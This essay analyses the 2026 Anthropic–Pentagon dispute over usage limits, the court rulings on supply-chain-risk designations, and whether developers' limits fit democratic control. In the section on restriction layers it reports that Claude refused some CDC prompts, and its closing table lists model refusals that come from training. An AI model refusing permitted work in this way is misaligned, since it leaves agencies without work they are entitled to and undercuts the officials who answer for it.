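# Democratic control over AI contractors supplying government, and developers' usage limits

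## How governments buy AI, and how Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Governments buy advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies, some of which set usage limits, or rules that forbid certain uses of their products. For example, a company may refuse to let a state use its model for mass surveillance of its own citizens or to fire weapons without a person's approval. Usage limits raise a question about democratic control, under which those who use state power answer to elected representatives and, through them, to voters. A limit may take a decision away from those representatives, but it may also stop officials from abusing a power that the law does not yet adequately regulate.

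The main test case comes from the United States. In February 2026 Anthropic, which trains the Claude AI models, refused to drop two usage limits from its terms with the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense. The government has called the department the Department of War since September 2025. Within days the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a term in procurement law for the danger that someone will tamper with a product to spy on or disrupt the systems that use it. Anthropic went to court twice. It won one case and lost the other, for which it has requested a rehearing.

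### From developer to agency

A contractor is any company that supplies government under contract. A prime contractor deals directly with the agency, and a subcontractor supplies the prime contractor. A developer, meaning a company that trains an AI model, can be either, and Anthropic was both. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users, though, reached Anthropic's model, Claude, through other companies' systems, called partner platforms. Defence contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government, or used it to make those products.

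Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how a model reaches the Pentagon in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic trains the model and delivers it to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test its security and behaviour. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but neither runs nor supervises these tests. The Pentagon puts the model into operational use only after it passes.

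From then on Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. It also cannot send out a patch, as the maker of ordinary software would, because a deployed model is static. Changing it means training a new model to replace it, and the new model must also go through the tests. Anthropic said in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the appeals court in April, that it can influence how its models work for the Pentagon only before deployment.

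Nearly all of this rests on Anthropic's own evidence. The Pentagon did not rebut that evidence in Lin's court, and by August it had backed away from its earlier claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to deployed models. It still argued that Anthropic could secretly change a model's behaviour to suit the company's moral and policy views before delivering it. The factual disagreement had therefore narrowed to the stage before delivery, when the developer controls the model and the government relies on testing.

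### Three layers of restriction

Both courts identified three ways developers can restrict a model: training, safeguards that operate while the model runs, and a usage policy. Much in the dispute depends on which of these is at issue.

Training shapes what the model tends to do. According to the D.C. Circuit's appeals judgment in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic has disabled Claude from tasks such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude on a "constitution", a written set of principles that includes weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. Because of restrictions that come from training, the model may decline a request wherever it runs, even if nobody at Anthropic is monitoring it.

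Run-time safeguards are separate software that monitors the model in use. On the commercial version of Claude, they can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful as it happens, and can sometimes intervene. The usage policy, by contrast, is an agreement by customers not to use Claude for listed purposes. Whether they keep to it depends on them, on what Anthropic can find out, and on what a contract lets Anthropic do about a breach.

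The Pentagon did not use the commercial version. Since March 2025 it had used Claude Gov, a line of models that Anthropic built for national-security customers, and there the layers looked different:

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Standard guardrails, under which the model may refuse to work with classified material | Different guardrails, with training to handle classified material |
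| Run-time safeguards | Detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene | Record a risk score for prompts; cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| Usage policy | The general policy | Fewer restrictions, but a ban on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare |

By January 2026 the government terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to tailor terms in this way where it judges the contractual limits and safeguards adequate. The two bans stayed in every version that applied to the Pentagon. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare covers, for instance, a system that selects a military target, decides that the conditions for attack are met, and launches the strike without human involvement.

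Lin found that both bans were purely contractual. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to search Americans' data in breach of the terms, Anthropic would not have seen it and could not have blocked it. The model might still have refused because of its training, and the appeals court's majority gave weight to that possibility. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had stopped government users' tasks more than once. In one known case, in 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The case is good evidence that training can interfere with an agency's work, but weaker evidence about Claude Gov, because the agency was using the commercial model.

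### From partnership to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The two bans were in force while the Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then cleared it to support classified projects. They were still in force when the company won the July 2025 agreement. They also remained in force a month later, when Anthropic arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches through the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government. Lin found no sign in the Pentagon's records that anyone there had identified Anthropic as a supply chain risk before March 2026.

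By Anthropic's account, the dispute began in September 2025, when the two sides started to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked for the first time to use the model for "all lawful uses". Such a clause permits any legal use, even one that the developer's own policy prohibits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in the talks but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where one mistake could kill soldiers or civilians, and that surveillance law predates what AI can do with large amounts of information about Americans.

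Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief and lead negotiator, traded emails and draft wording from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. They disagree about one exchange that mattered later. In a court declaration, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to telephone the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role in operational decisions. Both accounts may describe the same offer, since a customer needs some way to ask a supplier for exceptions it is willing to consider. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

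On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy, issuing a memo on AI strategy that required an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services. In a passage on "responsible AI", he promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". The memo left the negotiators much less room, because an exception for Anthropic would now have broken a rule that covered all suppliers.

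The quarrel also became public. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for firm limits on AI-enabled abuses within democracies, and press reports described the negotiations. Another complaint concerned an overseas military operation. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in it when speaking to a software vendor that supported the Pentagon. The record does not show whether the executive doubted the model's competence, the operation's legality or something else. Before the Pentagon took any action against the company, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

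Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, Hegseth would designate the company a supply chain risk, or else might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The threats were an odd pair, because Hegseth was treating Claude as both too dangerous to use and too valuable to do without.

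Anthropic refused on 26 February, and Amodei wrote in a public statement that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he argued that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do", and that in a narrow set of cases AI could undermine democratic values. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

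The government answered on social media the next day. At 3:47 p.m. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help. A little over an hour later Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

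### Two designations, two courts

Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March, in letters dated 3 March. The written determinations behind the letters were also dated 3 March, but the Pentagon disclosed them only after Anthropic had sued. Hegseth made one designation under Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, an older Pentagon law that covers national security systems, and another under Section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 act on the security of federal technology purchases. Michael had set out the reasoning in a four-page memo dated 2 March. On the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing that "I think we are very close here." No contract followed, and the Pentagon cancelled the $200 million agreement and gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

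Two courts have ruled because the dispute involves two statutes. Congress sent challenges under Section 4713 directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, while challenges to the use of Section 3252 begin in an ordinary trial court. Anthropic filed in both courts on 9 March, objecting to the label and the wider bans. It accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and did not ask either court to make it buy Claude.

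Anthropic won the first ruling on 26 March, when Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending the President's directive, Hegseth's directive and the Section 3252 designation while the case went on. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude by lawful means. On 8 April three appeals judges refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation, though they agreed to hear the case quickly. In their order, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, welcomed the decision and repeated the government's position that the military "needs full access to Anthropic's models" if they are part of its sensitive systems.

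MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported at the time that the two orders together barred Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon but let it keep working with other agencies. Defence contractors could still use Claude, except on Pentagon work. Meanwhile, parts of the government moved closer to the company. In April Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. White House officials met Amodei about it on 17 April, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to deploy it.

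In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and that Anthropic did not meet Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. The D.C. Circuit issued its final judgment on 25 September, upholding the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its opinions on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, she read the statute as aimed at hostile states and not covering a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

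Both judgments can stand because they concern different statutes, even though the judges disagree about why the government acted. The September judgment matters more for the Pentagon's purchasing because it lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its contracts and subcontracts whatever happens to the Section 3252 designation. The Pentagon had begun to replace Claude anyway. Its chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

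On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had excused both retaliation for speech and a designation without prior notice. The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a small number of cases to forecast from.

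## What democratic control asks of a contractor

Both sides in the Anthropic dispute appealed to democracy. Michael, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, was concerned with who decides. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), he called the company's limits undemocratic because they added to rules that Congress, the President and the agencies had made. Amodei, who was concerned with what a democracy should not do to its citizens, refused the Pentagon's terms in the same month, partly because he thought some uses of AI would undermine democratic values.

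Democratic control requires someone with a direct or delegated mandate from voters to authorise the use of state power. Elected representatives must then be able to demand an explanation, overrule the decision and remove whoever made it. Hegseth was not elected, but he meets this standard because the Senate confirmed him, the President can dismiss him and Congress can refuse him money. Democratic control over a contractor is less direct and runs through the officials who hire it. They answer for what they buy and how they use it, which they can do only if they know what they have bought.

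### Obedience, civilian control and the rule of law

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies, pay for them and make rules for them. A general or contractor who carries out a presidential order that Congress has forbidden therefore weakens democratic control, even though they are obeying the president. People often treat democratic control as obedience to the head of government. When President Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude, for example, he wrote that decisions about how the military fights belonged to "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF" and the leaders he appoints.

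Civilian control of the military also differs from democratic control. It means that civilians outrank officers, which can be true in a dictatorship. Soviet party leaders firmly controlled their generals but answered to no real electorate. In September 2022, eight former US defense secretaries and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff published an open letter on civilian control, which Dunlap (2023) examines in the *Harvard National Security Journal*. The signatories described civilian control as subject to the Constitution and shared among all three branches of government. They noted that officers swear their oath to the Constitution, not to an individual.

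Finally, the rule of law requires officials to act within legal limits that independent courts enforce. *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (Society for the Rule of Law, 2026) describes a brief supporting Anthropic, joined by several of the Society's members, which argued that the Pentagon had broken the supply chain statutes and the Constitution. The Pentagon could have done so even if Anthropic's limits were an affront to democracy. It could also act lawfully but escape democratic control, if it wrote the relevant rule itself and no representative looked at it.

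### What soldiers owe

The classic account of a soldier's duty to civilian leaders is *The Soldier and the State* (1957) by the political scientist Samuel Huntington. He saw military officers as professionals, like doctors or lawyers, whose expertise is managing violence for the state. In his view, officers must tell civilian leaders honestly what the military needs, advise them on the options, and then carry out their decision. An officer who foresees that a war will end in disaster should say so, and then fight it as well as possible. Huntington accepted that officers could disobey plainly illegal orders and that extreme moral conflicts could arise, but he thought private conscience would rarely justify refusal.

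Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) recast the relationship as one between a principal, who wants a job done, and an agent, who does it, knows more about it and may want something else. The civilians are the principal and the military is the agent. The agent can "work", doing the job as the civilians want, or "shirk". Shirking in Feaver's sense has little to do with laziness. It includes leaks, inflated cost estimates and slow compliance meant to kill a policy. Civilians choose how closely to watch and whether to punish. In a simplified form of the model, the agent works when

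p × c > g

where p is the chance that civilians catch and punish shirking, c is what the punishment costs the agent, and g is what the agent gains by getting its own way. Feaver added that civilians have a right to be wrong. An officer with better judgement than the elected leadership has no more authority to overrule it than an officer with worse.

Neither account fits a company without changes. A serving officer has taken an oath, lives under military law and cannot resign in the middle of a battle. These rules are strict for good reason, since soldiers have the weapons to overthrow the people they serve. A supplier has a contract. In the economic theory Feaver borrowed from, an agent may also turn the job down, so the principal must offer terms that the agent prefers to walking away, which economists call the participation constraint. Anthropic could turn the job down in a way that an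 army cannot. Openly rejecting a term is part of bargaining over whether to take the job, and is different from shirking after taking it.

Once a company signs a contract, it owes much of what soldiers owe. A developer that secretly weakened a model before delivering it, or delayed a repair to thwart an operation it disliked, would be shirking. Good motives would not excuse this, because officials cannot answer for a decision that someone else has changed without telling them.

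Huntington's duty to advise also fits a developer, up to a point. In a January email quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing how its models behave and fail, and were "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. That fairly describes the limit on autonomous weapons, which rested mainly on reliability, but it fits the surveillance limit less well. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than a user intended, but it also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. That is a political judgement, and building a model gives a company no special standing to make it. Huntington's officer would have complied after giving the advice, whereas Anthropic declined the terms and, as only a contractor can, offered to help the Pentagon move to another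 supplier.

### Private hands on public power

Philosophers who write about privatisation have a different worry, that the state may hand private bodies decisions that only public ones should make. The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli gives the fullest version of this argument in *The Privatized State* (2020). A company that runs a prison or a welfare office uses discretion, and its choices change what other people are free to do. Following Kant, Cordelli holds that no private person or organisation may rightfully impose its will on others, even when the results are good. Only citizens as a whole, acting through public institutions, may do that.

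Icardi (2024), in an essay also titled *The Privatized State*, asks why Cordelli does not build her theory on neo-republicanism, the view that people are free when nobody holds unchecked power over them. Cordelli replied that neo-republicanism and her Kantian theory disagree about the state itself. The neo-republican Philip Pettit regards it as "an unintended precipitate of human history", while in the Kantian tradition justice requires people to form one. The choice matters for AI contracts because a Kantian asks whether the person deciding has a public mandate, which no developer has, while a neo-republican asks whether anyone can check that person. A neo-republican would therefore worry as much about a spy agency without effective overseers as about a supplier with hidden influence over its product.

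Private bodies may not always fail Cordelli's test. A firm that applies a detailed public rule under close supervision may express the citizens' will better than an agency that writes its own rule in secret. Maffettone, in *The Privatized State, Output Legitimacy, and Market Structure*, also considers legitimacy earned through results and how the market is organised. Market organisation matters a good deal for AI, because a supplier's power depends on who else can do the job.

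Cordelli's argument goes further than opponents of usage limits want. If private wills must not shape public coercion, then two contractual bans are a small part of the problem. A developer's training also affects how a model summarises a suspect's file or which patterns it flags as suspicious, and an "any lawful use" clause leaves the developer in control of that training. The consistent remedy is public ownership, which an opinion article published by Fox News called for: "Government must own core military algorithms." This would in some ways be a return to older practice. According to CEPA's *The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance*, the Pentagon used to build critical technologies itself or tightly control their production.

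### The argument against developers' limits

Most critics of Anthropic do not go that far. They accept that the state buys from private companies and object to the conditions. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Decisions about force and surveillance belong to people who answer to voters.
2. A usage limit on the military or an intelligence agency is such a decision.
3. A company answers to no voter.
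4. So the limit is illegitimate.

Hegseth wrote that the President and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Michael gave more of the reasoning. He said he wanted guardrails, provided they suited military work, but would not let a company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, calls the underlying principle entirely defensible. Raytheon does not choose the targets for its missiles, and if every contractor could veto uses it found immoral, the military would have to work within a patchwork of private rules.

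Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence contractor Anduril, argues in a post quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* that limits that sound simple raise hard policy questions. What counts as autonomous? Is a weapon defensive if it protects a ship during an attack? What if it protects a fleet parked off a hostile coast? Whoever defines these words sets part of military policy, and Luckey thinks voters should be able to remove that person. Anduril has a commercial interest in the Pentagon buying autonomous systems freely, but the difficulty he describes is real.

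The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. Its position is more careful than Hegseth's. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department*, grants that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business", but says it may not become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". In this view, a supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, adds that a company cannot market itself as indispensable to the nation and then choose when the nation may use its product. The Justice Department's demand for full access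 was similarly limited to models that were part of the military's sensitive systems.

These are two separate arguments. Hegseth's applies to any limit on a lawful military use. It also seems to apply to a company that never bid for the contract, since that company also withholds a capability from elected leaders. The institute's version applies only when the state has come to depend on the supplier. It is the stronger argument, and it no longer includes the claim that every usage limit is a decision about force.

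### Does declining to sell decide policy?

Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, compared AI contractors with older suppliers in The Washington Times (2026). He wrote that Ford built thousands of B-24 bombers at its Willow Run plant during the Second World War and never asked to review the target lists, and that Oshkosh sells armoured vehicles to the military without commenting on where they go. He added that nobody asks the mechanic who tunes a fighter jet to approve its flight path.

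The examples of the mechanic and Ford's bombers are good arguments against a supplier that wants to choose targets, which Anthropic says it never tried to do, but weaker ones against a supplier that doubts its product will work. A mechanic has no say over the flight path but is supposed to refuse to certify an unsafe aircraft. Ford's bombers also had no trained tendencies, so Ford had less to warn about. These safety concerns don't justify the limit on surveillance, which needs a different argument.

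Suppose an arms maker offers a government rifles on the condition that police never use them against demonstrators. The condition has nothing to do with whether the rifles work. The government can accept it, buy elsewhere or make its own rifles. Whichever it chooses, the maker has decided only what it will sell, and ministers still decide how to police demonstrations and answer for those decisions. If the government accepts the condition and then breaks it, the maker may sue or stop selling, but it cannot stop the rifles from working.

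States attach conditions of this kind to one another's purchases. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany pass Swiss-made anti-aircraft ammunition on to Ukraine. Germany kept its policy of arming Ukraine, and the German manufacturer Rheinmetall set up a new production line at home. Swiss ministers do not answer to German voters, yet their condition only inconvenienced Germany and did not usurp its democracy. A condition is therefore not illegitimate merely because the seller does not answer to the buyer's electorate.

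Refusing to take part personally has a stronger claim to respect. Suppose a military prison hires a civilian doctor to treat detainees, and an officer asks the doctor to watch an interrogation and advise how much further it can go. The officer may have a legal opinion approving the methods, as the CIA did when Justice Department lawyers approved waterboarding in 2002. The doctor can refuse without deciding interrogation policy, because officials can still proceed and be held accountable for it. But a doctor who secretly sedated the detainee to end the session would be overruling those officials.

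Unlike a developer, the doctor is a person asked to carry out the act themselves, and can refuse as a matter of conscience. The doctor also has the backing of a profession's code of ethics. The American Medical Association tells physicians not to take part in interrogations. AI development has no licensing body or common code, so each developer writes its own limits and can change them. A developer's refusal is therefore closer to the arms maker's condition than to the doctor's refusal. It may be proper, but officials have less reason to defer to it.

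Wiblin (2026), who defends Anthropic, argues that critics use "believe in democracy" to mean two separate things, public control of policy and doing whatever the government wants. He associates a state's right to force people into work they oppose with countries such as China and North Korea. His argument is persuasive for individuals, but companies have a weaker claim to refuse, because they owe their legal form to the state and legislatures routinely attach duties to it. Still, the argument does show that people expect a democracy to include the freedom to turn down government work.

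The government's consent matters too. Pentagon officials, who do answer to voters, accepted both bans when Hegseth was already secretary. Wiblin suggests that a far-sighted secretary might even welcome such terms as a restraint on a less scrupulous successor. But there is a limit to such restraint, because voters may elect a government that wants it removed. In this case, the contract did not prevent the Pentagon from changing its mind and cancelling.

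### When a limit becomes an operational veto

An operational veto is a supplier's power to stop or delay a particular government operation. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting one. Such a veto would be much harder to reconcile with democratic control than a condition of sale, because a company would be judging live decisions that officials have to answer for.

The evidence that Anthropic sought a veto is thin. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that a dispute had arisen over whether the two bans covered Claude's use in an overseas operation, and that this left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. According to a Semafor report quoted in Stratechery, the trouble began at a routine check-in between Anthropic and Palantir, the software company through which officials used Claude. A Palantir executive came away thinking that Anthropic disapproved of the raid that captured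 the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and told the Pentagon. Anthropic disputed that impression, and one executive's impression of a conversation is poor proof of an attempted veto. The episode is better evidence for Luckey's point about definitions, since a customer in the middle of an operation may not know what a limit covers and may not want to ask.

Exceptions make this worse, whether or not Anthropic ever asked for the telephone calls that Michael described. Commanders can plan around a flat ban if they know about it in advance. A ban with exceptions on request means they have to consult the company while the operation is under way, even though it sounds more accommodating. A developer that wants to leave military decisions to officials should prefer narrow, fixed rules and settle any exceptions in writing before anyone needs them.

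### When scarcity turns a condition into control

All of this assumes that the state can buy from another supplier. In February 2026 Claude was the only AI model used for the military's most sensitive work, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), and a defence official said the Pentagon was still interested in it because it was so good. Yet in Fortune's *Hegseth to meet with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University said Anthropic had limited bargaining power because Google, Meta and xAI were willing to accept all lawful uses.

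Both descriptions were accurate, but at different times. On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, the Pentagon could not have replaced Claude in its classified systems. By September, it had moved most of its classified AI work to other models. A supplier's power over the state therefore depends more on how long it would take to replace, and what happens in the meantime, than on how many rivals it has. Anthropic's limits could have constrained the Pentagon during those months, but they could not have set its policy for long.

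A harder case would be one in which a company makes the only model that can detect a certain kind of missile in time, and refuses to let the army use it near a disputed border. If the government could not build a substitute for years, the refusal would decide defence policy for that border, and the institute's objection to a private veto would apply in full.

A scarcity of suppliers is a reason for the public's representatives as a whole to decide the developer's obligations, but it does not oblige the developer to do whatever the executive asks. A town's only water company has to serve everyone because the law requires it, and the law also sets the terms. A legislature could likewise require the developer to supply the army for fair payment and specify which uses the duty covers, or it could fund a public alternative. The executive is the customer in the dispute, so it should not be the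 only body that sets the customer's rights.

Even without such a law, a sole supplier owes the state more than an ordinary supplier does. It should disclose its limits before the state comes to rely on it, and keep the service running while officials find a replacement. Anthropic did reasonably well in both respects. The two bans had been in its government terms from the start, and as Wiblin points out, the contract did not allow it to cut the military off suddenly.

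Suppliers could also create scarcity together. If every capable developer banned the same use, the government would have no alternative supplier for it, and Wildeford's patchwork would become a single private rule. Competition between developers with different limits protects democratic control in a way that one company's restraint cannot. An agreement among developers to refuse the same uses would therefore need much more justification than one company's decision to refuse them.

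Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, presents an extreme version of the worry about private power. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson argues that if AI is that powerful, a company that keeps the final say over its models is building a rival to the state, which no government will tolerate. The company must therefore either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it. This prediction may well be right, but Wiblin objects that Thompson slides from describing what powerful governments tend to do to claiming that they are entitled to do it. He also notes that a government with this fear would regulate every leading developer. OpenAI's looser contract terms do not reduce whatever power it gains from its models.

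### Who speaks for the public when the legislature is silent?

Michael's case rests on the laws Congress has passed, but it has passed rather few in the two areas under dispute. He cited a robust set of laws on surveillance that had gone through the democratic process, but for autonomous weapons he cited regulations issued by the Pentagon, not Congress. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted a national security lawyer, found no statute specifically about autonomous weapons. The main rule is a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate", and the Pentagon can rewrite it at any time. Officials who act under the directive still answer to Congress, which could replace it. But a contractor that objects to the directive's vagueness is not contradicting anything Congress has decided.

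Under American law, silence from Congress does not by itself give an official the authority to act. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to head off a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an act and weakest when Congress has opposed it. When Congress has said nothing, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where his power depends on the circumstances. A private company, unlike an official, generally needs no legal authority to decline to do something.

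The executive has a good reply on procurement. Congress had addressed who protects the Pentagon's supply chain, and the D.C. Circuit held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's responsibility. So when Hegseth decided which AI models the Pentagon should buy, he was using a power that elected representatives had given him. Much more would be needed to show that he also spoke for the public on how much the state may find out about its citizens.

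Bulk analysis of purchased data is lawful mostly because legislators never had to consider whether it should be. Suppose an agency buys records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations from data brokers, and orders a model to build a profile of everyone in them. According to one anonymous paper, the agency may analyse what it buys as it likes, apart from certain mobile phone location data, which the Supreme Court protected in 2018. The main obstacle used to be cost, because no agency had the staff to read everything, but AI removes that obstacle.

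Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* argues that a company which refuses to assist domestic surveillance is following long-standing democratic limits rather than inventing a new principle. The article also notes that the Pentagon had not said it planned any such surveillance. Thompson also worries about what AI does to old protections, but wants new laws and stronger oversight, and thinks relying on an unelected executive would lead to something worse. The two largely agree on the remedy but disagree about what a supplier should do until the law is in place.

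The supplier's choice will have some effect either way. If it agrees to any lawful use, the executive gets to decide the question before Congress does, and Congress may find it harder to take away a capability that agencies already rely on. If it declines, it may delay the practice, though not for long if the agency has other suppliers. Declining seems to intrude less on Congress's role, at least while the refusal is open and other suppliers exist. But that defence holds only until Congress decides the question. If Congress debated bulk analysis and voted to allow it, a developer could still refuse the work on grounds of conscience or reliability, but it could no longer say that it was leaving the question to the public's representatives.

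## Ways a supplier can disagree with the state

An open refusal leaves officials free to buy elsewhere, but suppliers can object in other ways, some of which interfere far more with the state's decisions. In his memo of 2 March, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted at length, Michael placed several of these on a single scale of growing hostility. He wrote that the risk from Anthropic rose when it insisted on its terms, rose again when it asked for a role in approving operations, and rose further when it took the dispute to the press. The last act he listed was a question from the company's leadership about how the military was using Claude. An official planning an operation would want to separate these acts because, unlike a critical essay, a cut-off stops a model from working.

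### Exit, voice and their limits

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the standard account of how people respond to an organisation that disappoints them. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. A shopper who switches brands exits, and a party member who attacks the leadership at a conference uses voice. Loyalty, for Hirschman, is the attachment that makes people put off leaving and try to change things first, so a loyal member may well complain loudly. Hegseth had a different idea of loyalty when he accused Anthropic of "betrayal" and promised to find "a better and more patriotic service".

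Hirschman wrote mostly about customers and members, but his terms also fit sellers, whose public criticism is a form of voice. Amodei argued for limits on military AI in his January essay and again in a New York Times interview in February, and neither changed what Claude did for the Pentagon. The government later cited a harsher example, a message to staff that The Information had obtained and published. In it, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards for its own Pentagon deal "safety theater".

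In Hirschman's terms, refusing to sell is exit, or more exactly a refusal to enter. Selling on conditions falls somewhere between exit and voice. Hirschman placed boycotts there too, because boycotters leave but promise to return if the organisation changes. A developer with a usage limit makes a similar offer in advance, agreeing to supply the army only if it accepts the limit.

Hirschman also explained why an organisation might regret driving out its critics. The customers who care most about quality tend to leave first, and the organisation then stops hearing their complaints. Hegseth told Amodei, as a point in other vendors' favour, that they had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Their silence is not very reassuring if the concern is that a model might pick the wrong target. The Pentagon loses less by not hearing a supplier's views on surveillance law, because it can get such views from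 many other people.

A supplier that uses exit or voice tells the state that something is wrong and leaves it to decide what to do. A supplier can also change the outcome directly, by cutting off a service that soldiers are using or delivering a product that it has secretly weakened. Psychologists who later applied Hirschman's scheme to unhappy couples added another response, neglect, for partners who neither leave nor complain but let the relationship deteriorate. Neglect resembles Feaver's shirking, but it does not describe a model that declines a request because of how its developer trained it months earlier, possibly without anyone at the company knowing about the request.

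### Seven acts compared

It matters to the affected official whether a supplier acts openly, when it acts, whether anyone can undo the act, and how far the state can plan around it.

| Act | Openness | Timing | Reversibility | Can the state plan around it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | Open | Any time | Service unaffected | Yes |
| Refusing to sell | Open | Before a contract or at renewal | Supplier can change its mind | Yes, given another supplier and time to switch |
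| Selling on conditions | Open | Before a contract or at renewal | Both sides can renegotiate | Yes, if the wording is clear |
| Questioning a use under way | Open to the customer | During use or soon after | A clear answer can settle it | Mostly, but it raises doubts about what comes next |
| Model declines a task because of its training | General principles known, particular refusals often not | During use | Rewording may help; otherwise the developer must change the model | Partly, by testing |
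| Withdrawing service during use | Open once it happens | During use | Supplier can restore service, but not a lost opportunity | Only with a backup ready |
| Secret sabotage | Hidden | Before delivery or during use | Only after someone discovers it | Hardly at all |

Openness matters because officials can answer only for what they know about. It was also central to Judge Henderson's dissent in the D.C. Circuit, which distinguished sabotage from a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority required neither a bad motive nor secrecy, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic.

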